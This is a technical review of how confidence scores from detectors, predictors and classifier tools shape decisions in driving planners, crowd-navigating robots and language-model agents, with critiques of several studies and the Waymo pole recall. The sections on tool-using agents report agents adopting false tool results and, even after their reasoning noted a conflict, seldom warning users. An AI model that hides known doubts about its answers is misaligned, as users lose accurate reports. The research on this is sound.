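*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that better calibration does not guarantee a limit on the share of objects a detector misses. Calibration describes only the boxes in the detector's output list, so it does not cover a pedestrian for whom the network produced no usable box. To limit the share of pedestrians missed in fog, a car's designers have to count the misses on labelled frames recorded in fog.

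## Perception confidence inside a driving planner

A driving planner rarely uses a detector's scores directly. In most systems, a predictor first uses each object's class and recent movement to estimate where it could be over the next few seconds. The planner then uses the spread of those estimates to decide how much room to leave. Errors in detector scores can vary with box size, position and weather, and they can cause the planner to leave too much or too little room.

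### From predicted positions to a keep-out region

A common type of predictor outputs several possible futures for each nearby vehicle, such as going straight or turning right, and assigns each future a probability. For every time step in each future, it gives an expected position μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far and in which directions the true position is likely to fall from μ. The planner looks for a path that stays close to the intended route while keeping the chance of a collision below a limit. It carries out the first step of that path, receives new predictions and plans again, a method called model predictive control.

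Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, turn the collision limit into a region that the car must stay out of. They choose a probability p, for example 95%, and draw the ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with that probability:

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ β, with β = −2 ln(1 − p)

They then enlarge the ellipse by the dimensions of the two vehicles, because vehicles collide well before their centres meet. If the car's centre stays outside the enlarged region, the car cannot collide with the other vehicle while that vehicle's centre is inside the original ellipse. The chance of a collision at that time step is therefore at most 1 − p, if μ and Σ are right.

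Suppose the spread is the same in all directions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. For p = 95%, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 1.22 m. If the true standard deviation is 1 m, the circle contains the other vehicle's centre only 53% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 0.25 m, a radius of 0.61 m would be enough, so the car may wait behind a parked van that it could safely pass.

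This region is more cautious than the limit requires, although Shah and colleagues call it the smallest that guarantees the limit. When the other vehicle is outside the ellipse, it may be on any side, and most of those positions are far from the car. If p is 95% and the predicted standard deviation is correct, a car at the edge of the region has at most a 0.7% chance of colliding with the other vehicle. If the true standard deviation is twice the predicted one, the chance can reach 11%. The design therefore tolerates some overconfidence, but the car gives up even more space when the predictor is underconfident.

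### A detection score turned into a distance

A simpler design uses the detection score itself to set the distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Uncertainty Aware Autonomous Cooperative Planning*, planned lane changes for groups of connected cars, each of which keeps at least this far from every car it detects:

d = d_min + (1 − ρ) × d_max

Here ρ is the confidence score, d_min is a fixed minimum distance and d_max is the detector's largest error. If d_max is 2 m, a score of 0.7 adds 0.6 m and a score of 1 adds nothing.

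The formula treats a low score ρ as a sign of a large error in the other car's estimated position, heading or speed, not as a low chance that the car is real. But a badly placed box can still have a high score, and the formula then adds almost no extra room. Zhang and colleagues begin with a limit on the chance of a collision, but the limit does not appear in the formula, so the distance is the same whether the designers accept a 1% chance or a 20% chance.

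The cars share their detections, and for each object the system keeps the detection with the highest score. If three cars score the same vehicle 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the extra distance is 0.2 m. This makes sense if the 0.9 comes from the car with the clearest view, but if it comes from an overconfident detector, its score determines the extra distance for every car that receives the message.

In 20 simulated runs with six cars, the method succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 65% and 55% for two planners that did not model these uncertainties. But Zhang and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.7 in this test, so every car got the same extra 0.6 m margin, and the result cannot show whether real scores are informative. In a separate demonstration, a working lidar detector misplaced the box of a partly hidden car and gave it a low score. The wider margin prevented a collision that happened when the planner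 ignored uncertainty. This is better evidence for using the score, though it comes from a single scene.

### The nuPlan comparison

Shah and colleagues tested whether a planner drives better when its predictor accounts for uncertainty about each object's class. They compared two predictors, Trajectron++ and HAICU, in the same planner. Trajectron++ treats each object's most likely class as certain. HAICU, from *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021), builds on Trajectron++ by adding the full list of class probabilities to the input.

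Ivanovic and colleagues wanted the full list of class probabilities because the most likely class alone can be unreliable. In a large driving dataset from the company Lyft, 2.1% of objects changed their most likely class while in view, and smoothing over half a second corrected only 1–3% of those cases. When a perception system labels a car as a pedestrian, the spread of Trajectron++'s predictions can grow sharply and change the planned path. But Lyft's class probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so Ivanovic and colleagues released their own dataset, PUP, with unfiltered probabilities from a self-driving fleet in Tokyo.

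PUP's probabilities appear to err in the opposite direction, towards too little confidence. On separate human-labelled data from the same region, the classifier's top class was right 96.8% of the time. At that accuracy, calibrated probabilities over 11 classes would have an average entropy (a measure of how spread out they are) of at most 0.22, but PUP's average for cars is 1.10. This may do HAICU little harm as long as the distortion is consistent, because HAICU learns from examples which movements tend to follow a given pattern of scores. Replacing the classifier could change the distortion and make HAICU's predictions worse.

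Shah and colleagues trained both predictors on PUP and tested them on nuPlan, a driving benchmark. The tests were closed-loop, so each decision changed where the simulated car was at the next step, and the surrounding traffic reacted. They added a baseline that assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity and uses a standard deviation of 0.14 m no matter how far ahead it predicts.

The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 1. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes it as a weighted average of terms such as progress, comfort and time to collision, multiplied by terms that can reduce the score to zero, such as the one for collisions that are the car's fault. The table gives results for predictions 8 seconds ahead, with standard errors where they matter for the comparison.

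| nuPlan, 8 seconds ahead | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Progress, as a share of the expert driver's | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
| Time to collision (seconds) | 2.52 ± 0.65 | 1.19 ± 0.40 | 1.69 ± 0.75 |
| Average position error, best of five samples (metres) | 5.70 | 4.71 | 3.87 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 1.95 | 3.29 | 1,720 |
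| ECE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Its lead over constant velocity is only 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.06, so it doesn't establish a difference. With predictions 3 seconds ahead, the scores were 0.72, 0.64 and 0.70, and none of the gaps is clearly larger than the noise. None of these planners is especially strong. For comparison, *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports about 0.92 for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, on a standard set of nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic.

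Shah and colleagues conclude that the car drives better because HAICU's predictions are better calibrated, but their own calibration measure, ECE, does not support the claim of better calibration. For predicted positions, ECE measures the difference between the stated share of true positions inside the predicted regions and the actual share. On nuPlan, HAICU's ECE equals that of Trajectron++ at 8 seconds and is slightly worse at 3 seconds (0.19 compared with 0.17). On PUP, it is better at 8 seconds (0.14 compared with 0.16) and worse at 3 seconds (0.20 compared with 0.16).

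The case for HAICU therefore rests on likelihood, which is high when a predictor assigns high probability density to the position the vehicle reached. Likelihood reflects the accuracy, width and shape of the predictions. HAICU had the better likelihood despite larger position errors, which suggests that its spreads suited its errors better. The researchers also cite its lower entropy, but entropy measures only how narrow the predictions are, so a dangerously overconfident predictor also has very low entropy. Judging by the entropy figures at 8 seconds, HAICU's predicted regions had about one sixth the area of Trajectron++'s. A car with smaller regions to avoid has more room to make progress, whether or not the regions are calibrated.

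The constant-velocity baseline fits poorly with the claim that likelihood predicts good driving. Its likelihood was by far the worst, yet its driving score was well above Trajectron++'s. Shah and colleagues suggest that many vehicles in nuPlan keep a steady speed, which would explain the baseline's accurate positions. In that case, accurate positions can make up for an almost meaningless spread, at least in this benchmark.

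The gain also can't come from passing class probabilities to the predictor at run time, because nuPlan doesn't supply any. It may come from training on class probabilities or from another difference between the predictors. HAICU uses the same network weights for every class, while Trajectron++ has separate components for each, and HAICU has a simpler model of how objects move. Shah and colleagues nonetheless say that class uncertainty is the only difference.

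Ivanovic and colleagues had already measured how much these other changes matter. They tested a version of HAICU that received a 1 for the most likely class and a 0 for all the others. On PUP, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.04 for Trajectron++, −0.23 for this version and −0.35 for full HAICU. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from changes other than the class probabilities. On the Lyft data, where the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1, the two versions of HAICU performed almost identically and both beat Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues did not run the reduced version in the nuPlan planner, so it is unclear whether class uncertainty contributed anything to the driving.

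The planner may also respond differently when its decisions affect later steps. Ivanovic's *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, an open-loop forerunner of the study, returned the car to its recorded position at every step. It found only minor differences between the plans, even though one model's predictions were measurably better.

### Rescaling the predicted spread

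Shah and colleagues tested the effect of spread more directly by multiplying every predicted covariance by a factor α before passing it to the planner. A factor of 1/4 halves the standard deviation, and a factor of 4 doubles it.

| Closed-loop score | α = 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

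The researchers infer that HAICU's predictions are too cautious, because its score was highest at α = 1/3. The gain over unscaled predictions is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.05. Unscaled HAICU also scored 0.73 here but 0.79 in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than the gain. Even if shrinking the spread does improve the score, that would not prove that the predictor was underconfident, because the keep-out region is more cautious than the collision limit requires.

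The driving scores do not support their description of HAICU as responding predictably to rescaling and Trajectron++ as erratic. Trajectron++'s score falls almost steadily as the spread grows, while HAICU's moves up and down. The test does give fairly good evidence that very wide spreads harm this planner, since HAICU scored 0.12 less at α = 5 than at α = 1/4, a difference of about twice the standard error. It also shows that width is not Trajectron++'s only problem, because cutting the area of its regions to a quarter raised its score only from 0.56 to 0.58.

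Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, isolated the effect of calibration better. They trained four pedestrian predictors twice, with the same network designs but different training losses. The first was the usual loss, which rewards giving the true positions a high likelihood. The second was their own, which penalizes a predictor when the true positions fall inside its confidence regions too often or too rarely. They then used each predictor to steer a simulated robot through recorded crowds from four datasets.

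The calibration error fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The success rate, meaning the share of trips completed without a collision or a standstill, rose in 10, stayed the same in one and fell in five. It tended to rise where calibration improved substantially. In the most striking case, a predictor's average position error almost tripled, from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, while its calibration error fell from 0.157 to 0.060. The robot's success rate rose from 80% to 91%, or about five more successful trips out of 44, but the trips took twice as long. The researchers tuned the training settings for their own loss but kept the published settings for the usual loss, which may have favoured their method.

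### Planned risk and actual collisions

A planner that limits the chance of a collision has to estimate that chance, so researchers can check the estimate against what happens. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) reports such a check, using a simulated wheeled robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. The planner samples 400 possible control sequences, estimates the collision risk of each and combines the sequences, giving more weight to those with lower cost-function values. The risk estimate accounts for uncertainty about the pedestrians' future positions and the robot's own position.

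The researchers deliberately made each of these spreads too narrow or too wide. The table shows the results in the most crowded corridor. A collision means that the centres of the robot and a pedestrian came within 0.8 m of each other.

| Pedestrian spread | Robot position spread | Average predicted risk per step | Steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Too narrow | 0.09% | 4.82% | 87.7% |
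| Too narrow | Too wide | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47.3% |
| Too wide | Too narrow | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95.4% |
| Too wide | Too wide | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67.3% |

The planner underestimated the risk in every row, by a factor of 2.6 to more than 100. When both spreads were too narrow, its Brier score was 0.047, slightly worse than the 0.046 it would have scored by always predicting the average collision rate. A designer who saw only the planner's estimates would have believed that the robot met a 1% limit in three of the four settings.

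When only the pedestrian spread was too wide, the robot slowed down and nearly always reached the goal. But when both spreads were too wide, it sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 m/s, and its success rate fell by 28 percentage points even though its predicted risk halved. Serfling and colleagues attribute the second result to probability dilution: if a pedestrian could be almost anywhere, the chance of them being in any particular spot is small, so every path looks safe.

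The planner used by Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues approximates the chance of a collision as the probability density at the robot's position multiplied by a collision area of about 0.5 m². For a pedestrian expected 1 m away, a standard deviation of 0.3 m gives a chance of 0.3%. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.7 m raises the chance to 5.9%, but increasing it further to 2 m lowers the chance to 1.8%. Once the standard deviation exceeds 0.63 m, the estimated chance stays below the planner's 20% limit even if the robot drives straight through the pedestrian's expected position. The planner avoids this only because it also enforces a fixed minimum distance of 0.8 m and penalizes getting close.

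Underconfidence therefore has opposite effects in two designs that are both described as limiting the chance of a collision. The keep-out region used by Shah and colleagues always grows with the spread, so underconfidence hinders the vehicle's progress. A limit on the estimated chance at one spot can stop having any effect as the spread grows, so underconfidence can make driving less safe.

The evidence that dilution caused the failures in the corridor is less certain. Widening the pedestrian spread improved the success rate whatever the spread of the robot's own position, but widening the robot's spread always reduced it. The researchers widened the robot's spread by raising the assumed motion noise in its localization software, which could also have made the position estimates worse. One equation in the paper also caps the collision chance at 5%, while another rejects a path only above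 95%, so it is unclear how often the limit affected the robot's path.

### A learned driver with perfect uncertainty information

These planners follow explicit rules for responding to uncertainty, whereas a learned driving policy's response depends on its training. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train agents to drive 150 m along a straight road behind cars that braked periodically. The agents could only accelerate or brake. They received a simplified overhead image from which the researchers sometimes removed one or more of the surrounding cars.

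One agent trained on correct images, another on altered images, and a third on altered images plus a signal that identified which cars were missing. The signal was always correct, so the experiment isolates the use of uncertainty information from the problem of calibrating it.

The agent trained on correct images always crashed when the car directly ahead was missing from the image. The agent trained on altered images drove more defensively, keeping its distance and braking often. The agent that also received the signal used it to adjust its distance, following more closely when the cars ahead were visible and dropping back when they were not. In tests that mixed correct and altered images, it braked in 57% of steps, compared with 70% for the agent without the signal, and followed at an average distance of 29 m instead of 38 m.

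The agent with the signal also finished the route in only 20 of its 60 mixed trials (33%), while the agent without it finished 35 of 60 (58%). It finished less often in each of the other four test conditions too, including the one with correct images. Its total reward in the mixed trials was 16% lower. Its trials were shorter, but a collision ends a trial, and it covered less distance on average. The shorter trials therefore don't by themselves show what Grabowsky and colleagues conclude, that the signal generally lets the agent finish faster while accounting for risk.

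Extra information cannot make an ideal agent worse, because the agent could ignore it. The result is therefore evidence about this training process, with one selected policy per condition, rather than about the value of knowing when perception is unreliable. The rewards may have contributed to the result. The agent earned between 3 and 5 points for each metre of progress. In a collision it lost 50 points, equal to 10 to 17 metres of progress, plus whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. Near the end of the road, that is a small penalty for a crash. As with a decision threshold, accurate uncertainty information leads to safe choices only if the penalties are right.

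### Waymo's pole recall

Companies rarely publish how their planners use perception scores, but one recall offers some evidence. On May 21, 2024, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over. Gizmodo reported that it was travelling at 8 miles per hour. The car had no passengers and no one was hurt. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles, its entire fleet according to ABC News (*Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*).

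Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists four conditions that together could lead to a collision with a pole: the pole is within the boundaries of the road; the map shows no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface; the perception system has given the pole a "low damage score"; and the pole is in the car's intended path, with nothing else near it that the car would avoid.

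The filing shows that the car's path depended on a score from perception. The system had probably detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score. Waymo didn't define the score, give its value, say what threshold the planner applied or report the cause of the defect. The score's name might refer to the chance that hitting the object would cause damage, to the amount of damage, or to a category with no numerical meaning. If the score estimated the amount of damage, the mistake was about the severity of a collision, not its probability. The filing doesn't show that the score was a probability or that it was miscalibrated.

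Waymo finished updating the software and the map by June 6. It described the software change only as improving the response to poles and similar permanent objects, which could mean a different score, a different threshold or a new rule. In the map, Waymo added hard road edges between these objects and the drivable surface, which removes one of the four conditions for a collision even if perception still gives the pole a low score.

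## A classifier called as a tool by a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model request actions, shows the model the results, and repeats until the model gives an answer. When one of these actions runs a classifier, the model receives the label and confidence score as text. In the planners described above, a programmer usually wrote the rule that turned a score into a distance, a risk estimate or a choice between skills. An agent often has no such rule, so the language model decides how to use the label and score.

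### What the agent receives

To call the classifier, the model writes a line such as "ACTION: gnn_predict()". The surrounding program recognizes the pattern, runs the classifier and adds its output, such as "class=7 conf=0.80", to the conversation. The model then writes either another action or its final answer.

An agent that receives the text "conf=0.80" can't tell from it whether anyone calibrated the score, on what data, how often the classifier is right overall, or whether the present case resembles the ones it was trained on. In a medical example from *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026), the instructions to a chest X-ray agent describe six diagnostic tools, each of which "returns a score for the queried condition", and ask for a final probability between 0 and 1. They advise the agent to compare several tools but don't explain how any tool's score relates to the chance of disease.

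### An agent with a graph neural network

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) tested what an agent does with such a result. The task was to assign papers from a 169,000-paper citation network to one of 40 subjects. The tool was a graph neural network (GNN), a classifier that uses information from a paper and those linked to it by citations. The researchers trained the GNN beforehand and left it unchanged during the test.

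They compared four ways of classifying the same papers:

- an agent that could call the GNN;
- an agent that could look up as many as ten neighbouring papers and see the subjects of those in the training set;
- the GNN alone;
- an agent with no graph tool, which had only the title and abstract.

The agent with the GNN could request three signals through separate calls: a label with a confidence score, an anomaly score, and the probability of a link to a given neighbour. The researchers told the agent that a higher anomaly score meant the GNN was more likely to be wrong. Each agent could make up to six tool calls per paper.

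Besides accuracy, the researchers measured agreement, the share of papers on which the agent's answer matched the GNN's label. They also computed the accuracy of an "oracle", an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever any of the three agents gives one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 250 papers per row.

| Neighbours sharing the paper's subject | Agent with GNN | Agent with neighbour lookup | GNN alone | Agent with no graph tool | Oracle | Agreement with GNN |
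|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 97.6% |
| 30% to 70% | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 97.6% |
| 70% or more | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 99.2% |

The agent chose a different label from the GNN's on only 14 of the 750 papers. In 83% of cases it made one call, which returned the label, and did not request the anomaly score.

Following the GNN was a sensible default, although Wang and Vemuri call it blind deference. Averaged over the three groups, the GNN was right 48% of the time, compared with 26% for the agent without a graph tool. If the agent's own answer has a 26% chance of being right, the agent should keep the GNN's label even when the GNN's calibrated confidence is only 0.35. Deferring is a mistake only on papers where the agent has a better answer.

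The agent with the GNN could not call the neighbour lookup, which belonged to a different arm of the experiment, although Wang and Vemuri describe it as available and unused. The lookup reached an accuracy of 0.81, while the GNN reached 0.71. The ten-point loss therefore came from the designer's choice of tool. The agent's alternative to the GNN was to judge from the title and abstract, which gave an accuracy of 0.42 on the same papers.

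Agreement with the GNN rose with model size, from 0.60 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.97 at 3 billion and 0.98 at 7 billion. The 1.5-billion model departed from the GNN more often than the larger two, but its accuracy was 12 to 28 percentage points below the GNN's. Two 7-billion models from other families, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the GNN on 53% and 60% of papers. They were also less accurate than the GNN, at 0.32 and 0.36 against 0.49.

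Near-total agreement may therefore be partly specific to the Qwen family, although it recurred when the researchers tested Qwen on a network of Wikipedia articles. The experiment included no model above 7 billion parameters. Because the prompt told the agents to call tools for evidence before answering, the calls show only that the agents followed instructions, and how they used the label afterwards is more informative.

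### A gate that decides when to use the tool

In the proposed repair, a gate makes the choice instead of the agent. It checks how uniform the known subjects of a paper's neighbours are. If they are uniform enough, the gate uses the answer from the neighbour-lookup agent. Otherwise, it uses the answer from the agent with the GNN.

The gate raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.83 on papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject. It lowered accuracy from 0.44 to 0.41 in the middle group and from 0.29 to 0.18 in the lowest, so overall accuracy fell from 0.481 to 0.475. An early evaluation on one random sample had suggested an overall gain of 0.07, but the gain disappeared when the researchers used five samples.

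They then trained a router on four features: the uniformity of the neighbours' subjects, their disagreement, the number of neighbours, and the GNN's confidence score. The router reached 0.496. To estimate how well any router could do with these features, they looked up similar papers in the other samples and used whichever method had worked best on those. This reached 0.537, while the oracle reached 0.656. The features therefore recovered at most about a third of the possible gain of 0.175, and only 12–14% on the Wikipedia articles.

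Part of the remaining gain is probably impossible for any gate to achieve. When several agents guess, one may be right by luck, and the oracle's score includes every lucky guess because the oracle is given the correct answers. The estimate also leaves out the anomaly score, and Wang and Vemuri do not report how well that score predicts the GNN's errors. It is therefore unclear whether a second call would have helped the agent.

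### Misreading the number and ignoring it

An agent can misuse a confidence score of 0.8 by treating it as an 80% chance that the label is right when the true rate is 60%, or by accepting the label whatever the score is. Recalibration fixes the first error by replacing 0.8 with 0.6, but it doesn't help an agent that ignores the score, because the label stays the same.

The GNN experiment suggests the second error, since the agent kept nearly every label from a classifier that was wrong more than half the time. But the researchers did not control the GNN's confidence scores, which may have been high even when its labels were wrong. A direct test would show the agent the same case and label with different scores and count how often it adopts the label. No published study of a classifier tool appears to have run this test.

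Correlations can't replace that test. *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners* (2023) found that language models given a small classifier's prediction in the prompt did better when the classifier's confidence score was higher. But a model that copied every label would show the same pattern if the classifier was right more often at high scores.

The nearest test, reported in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), concerns web search. The researchers gave six models false search results, each labelled with a reliability of 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95. When told to consider these labels, the models adopted the false answer in 71.5%, 71.8% and 73.7% of cases, respectively. Without that instruction, the rates were 75.3%, 74.7% and 75.8%. The difference between 0.10 and 0.95 was not statistically significant with or without the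 instruction, after correction for multiple comparisons. Labels in words had a slightly larger effect, with adoption rates of 70.3% for "low" and 74.9% for "high".

A model that treated 0.10 as a 10% chance that a result was correct should have rejected most of these results. But the prompt did not define "reliability", and every result in a search had the same label, so the model had no better-rated result to choose.

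Models do respond to a number whose meaning the prompt spells out, though not always in proportion. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model, which was right a stated percentage of the time, had chosen the other answer. If p is Gemma's confidence in its first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule favours switching when

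p × (1 − a) < (1 − p) × a,

which simplifies to p < a. Gemma should therefore switch only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. When its first answer was hidden, it switched more than half the time up to a confidence of 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the switching points were 0.92 and 0.96. Gemma used the number in the right direction but gave opposing advice far too much weight.

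Worked examples can also show a model how much to trust a score. In *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a classifier's label and confidence score, along with 32 other cases that included the classifier's output and the correct answer. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, GPT-3.5 changed 12.5% of the labels, mostly those with low scores, and accuracy rose from the classifier's 83.1% to 86.0%. With the worked examples but no scores, accuracy stayed at 83.1%. Without the worked examples, accuracy was 83.6% whether or not the prompt included the score. The effects were much smaller on the other two datasets.

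Another option is to do the arithmetic before the agent sees the result. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to a classifier that checks chest X-rays for eight findings. The agent received either the classifier's raw numbers, including a measure of uncertainty, or a yes-or-no warning computed from them. It could then commit to a diagnosis or ask for further checks, such as a second reading by a radiologist.

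The agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors with raw numbers and 79% with the warning. On the half of the findings where the classifier was most uncertain, confident misdiagnoses fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Some of that drop came from the agent being more cautious and asking for checks on 84% of these findings instead of 66%.

This repair works because the agent defers to the warning. It also means that whoever designs the warning, rather than the agent, sets the decision threshold. Hauke and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes the share of errors caught plus the share of correct findings passed, without weighing how serious each kind of mistake is.

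Some stronger models handle reliability well when they have complete information. Chu and Huang (2026, *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*) gave seven models 324 scenarios that stated how an imperfect partner behaves and what each action costs. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. In one scenario, every model except Sol chose a check that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. A tool that returns "conf=0.80" supplies none of this information, so Sol's result does not show how it would treat such a score.

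### When tools return false results

Larger models also defer to tools, including tools that aren't classifiers. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They changed the part of each result that mattered for the answer, for instance by naming a former German chancellor as the current one, and measured how often the agent's final answer contained the false information.

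The average adoption rate was 68.0% for web search, 40.1% for the summaries and 35.5% for code. On the questions that a model usually answered correctly without a tool, the rates were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. In a smaller test, four more capable models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the false search results.

These rates don't measure the harm to expect in ordinary use, where most results are correct and trusting the search tool is a good default. Without tools, the 14 models answered 55% of the search questions correctly, while six of them reached 94% with unaltered search results.

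More worryingly, agents sometimes kept a false result after noticing a problem. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct number in 73% and 64%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers based on false search or code results included a warning to the user.

The researchers tried three extra instructions on six of the models. "Compare" told the agent to check the result against its own knowledge, "verify" told it to look for independent evidence if the two conflicted, and "disclose" told it to report any conflict to the user. The table shows accuracy when the result was correct (higher is better) and adoption of false results (lower is better).

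| Tool and measure | No extra instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Summaries: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

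"Verify" offers the best balance because it reduces adoption of false results from all three tools with almost no loss of accuracy. "Compare" reduces it further for search and summaries but also makes agents reject correct information. With either one, agents still adopted at least two thirds of the false search results.

Further training helped even less. The most consistent method, training models to prefer responses that resisted a false result over those that adopted it, lowered adoption in all three models tested, but by less than five percentage points. Adjusting the models' internal activations while they ran reduced one model's adoption of false code results from 58% to 45% and slightly raised its accuracy, but it did not improve accuracy much in the other two.

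An agent also needs independent evidence to verify a tool's output. It can redo a sum or repeat a search, but if it has only one classifier, it may have no such evidence about the label. If it has several, it can learn from experience which to trust. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) trains a chest X-ray agent this way, rewarding it according to the outcome of its choice when the tools disagree.

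### Combining the tool's uncertainty with the model's

Instead of changing how the agent behaves, a designer can estimate how far to trust its final answer. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, do this with entropy, written H, which is zero when one outcome is certain. Let x be the question, a the tool call, z the tool's output and y the final answer. If the final answer depends on the tool call only through the tool's output, then

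H(y|x) = H(a|x) + H(z|a) + H(y|z,x) − H(a|x,y) − H(z|y,a)

The three added terms measure the uncertainty in the model's call to the tool, in the tool's output, and in the model's answer given that output. The subtracted terms remove uncertainty that doesn't affect the answer, such as when two outputs would lead to the same answer. They are very hard to calculate because they involve every call the model might have made.

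Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore consider questions that are hard to answer without the tool and almost trivial with it. In that case the answer reveals the tool's output, so H(z|y,a) is close to zero. It reveals little about the call that the question didn't already determine, so H(a|x) and H(a|x,y) nearly cancel. This leaves

H(y|x) ≈ H(z|a) + H(y|z,x)

Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.64. An agent that always repeats the classifier's top label has an answer entropy of 0, so it seems certain if judged by its answers alone. Adding the classifier's entropy gives a total of 0.64, which includes the classifier's uncertainty. An agent that defers as completely as Qwen did with the GNN would need this correction.

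The researchers tested the sum on questions about iris flowers and diabetes, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best version had an AUROC between 0.675 and 0.845. The model's uncertainty alone had an AUROC of 0.515 to 0.667, and the tool's alone had 0.642 to 0.806, so most of the useful information came from the tool. Adding the model's uncertainty to the tool's raised AUROC by 0.06 or less in five of the six comparisons, and some of that gain could be chance because each dataset had only 120 test questions.

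The method assumes that the tool's reported uncertainty is reliable, and the experiment ensured this by using a simulated classifier. For half the questions, the classifier picked a class at random and reported equal probabilities. For the rest, it gave the correct class a high probability. A real classifier might report 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 when the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its entropy would then be 0.39 instead of 1.04, and the combined estimate would understate how uncertain the answer is. Even with a reliable tool, the combined estimate is an entropy, not a probability of being correct, so a designer would have to calibrate it before comparing it with a decision threshold based on costs.

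## An agent's own stated confidence as a signal to search, act or stop

An agent can also give its own work a confidence score, an estimate of how likely its next step is to be right. Before the agent answers a question, runs a command or sends an email, the surrounding program compares this score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the agent acts; otherwise it searches for more evidence, asks the user a question or hands the task to a person. The score usually comes from the same model that chose the answer, so whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also make it too confident.

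### The rule for acting

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) applies the cost rule for classifiers to an agent deciding whether to execute a tool call. If a correct call scores 1, a wrong call scores −c and making no call scores 0, the agent should make the call when the chance that it is correct is above c / (1 + c). Looking up the wrong tennis player does little harm, so c might be 1/9, which gives a threshold of 0.1. Deleting the wrong files does much more harm, so c might be 9, which gives a threshold of 0.9.

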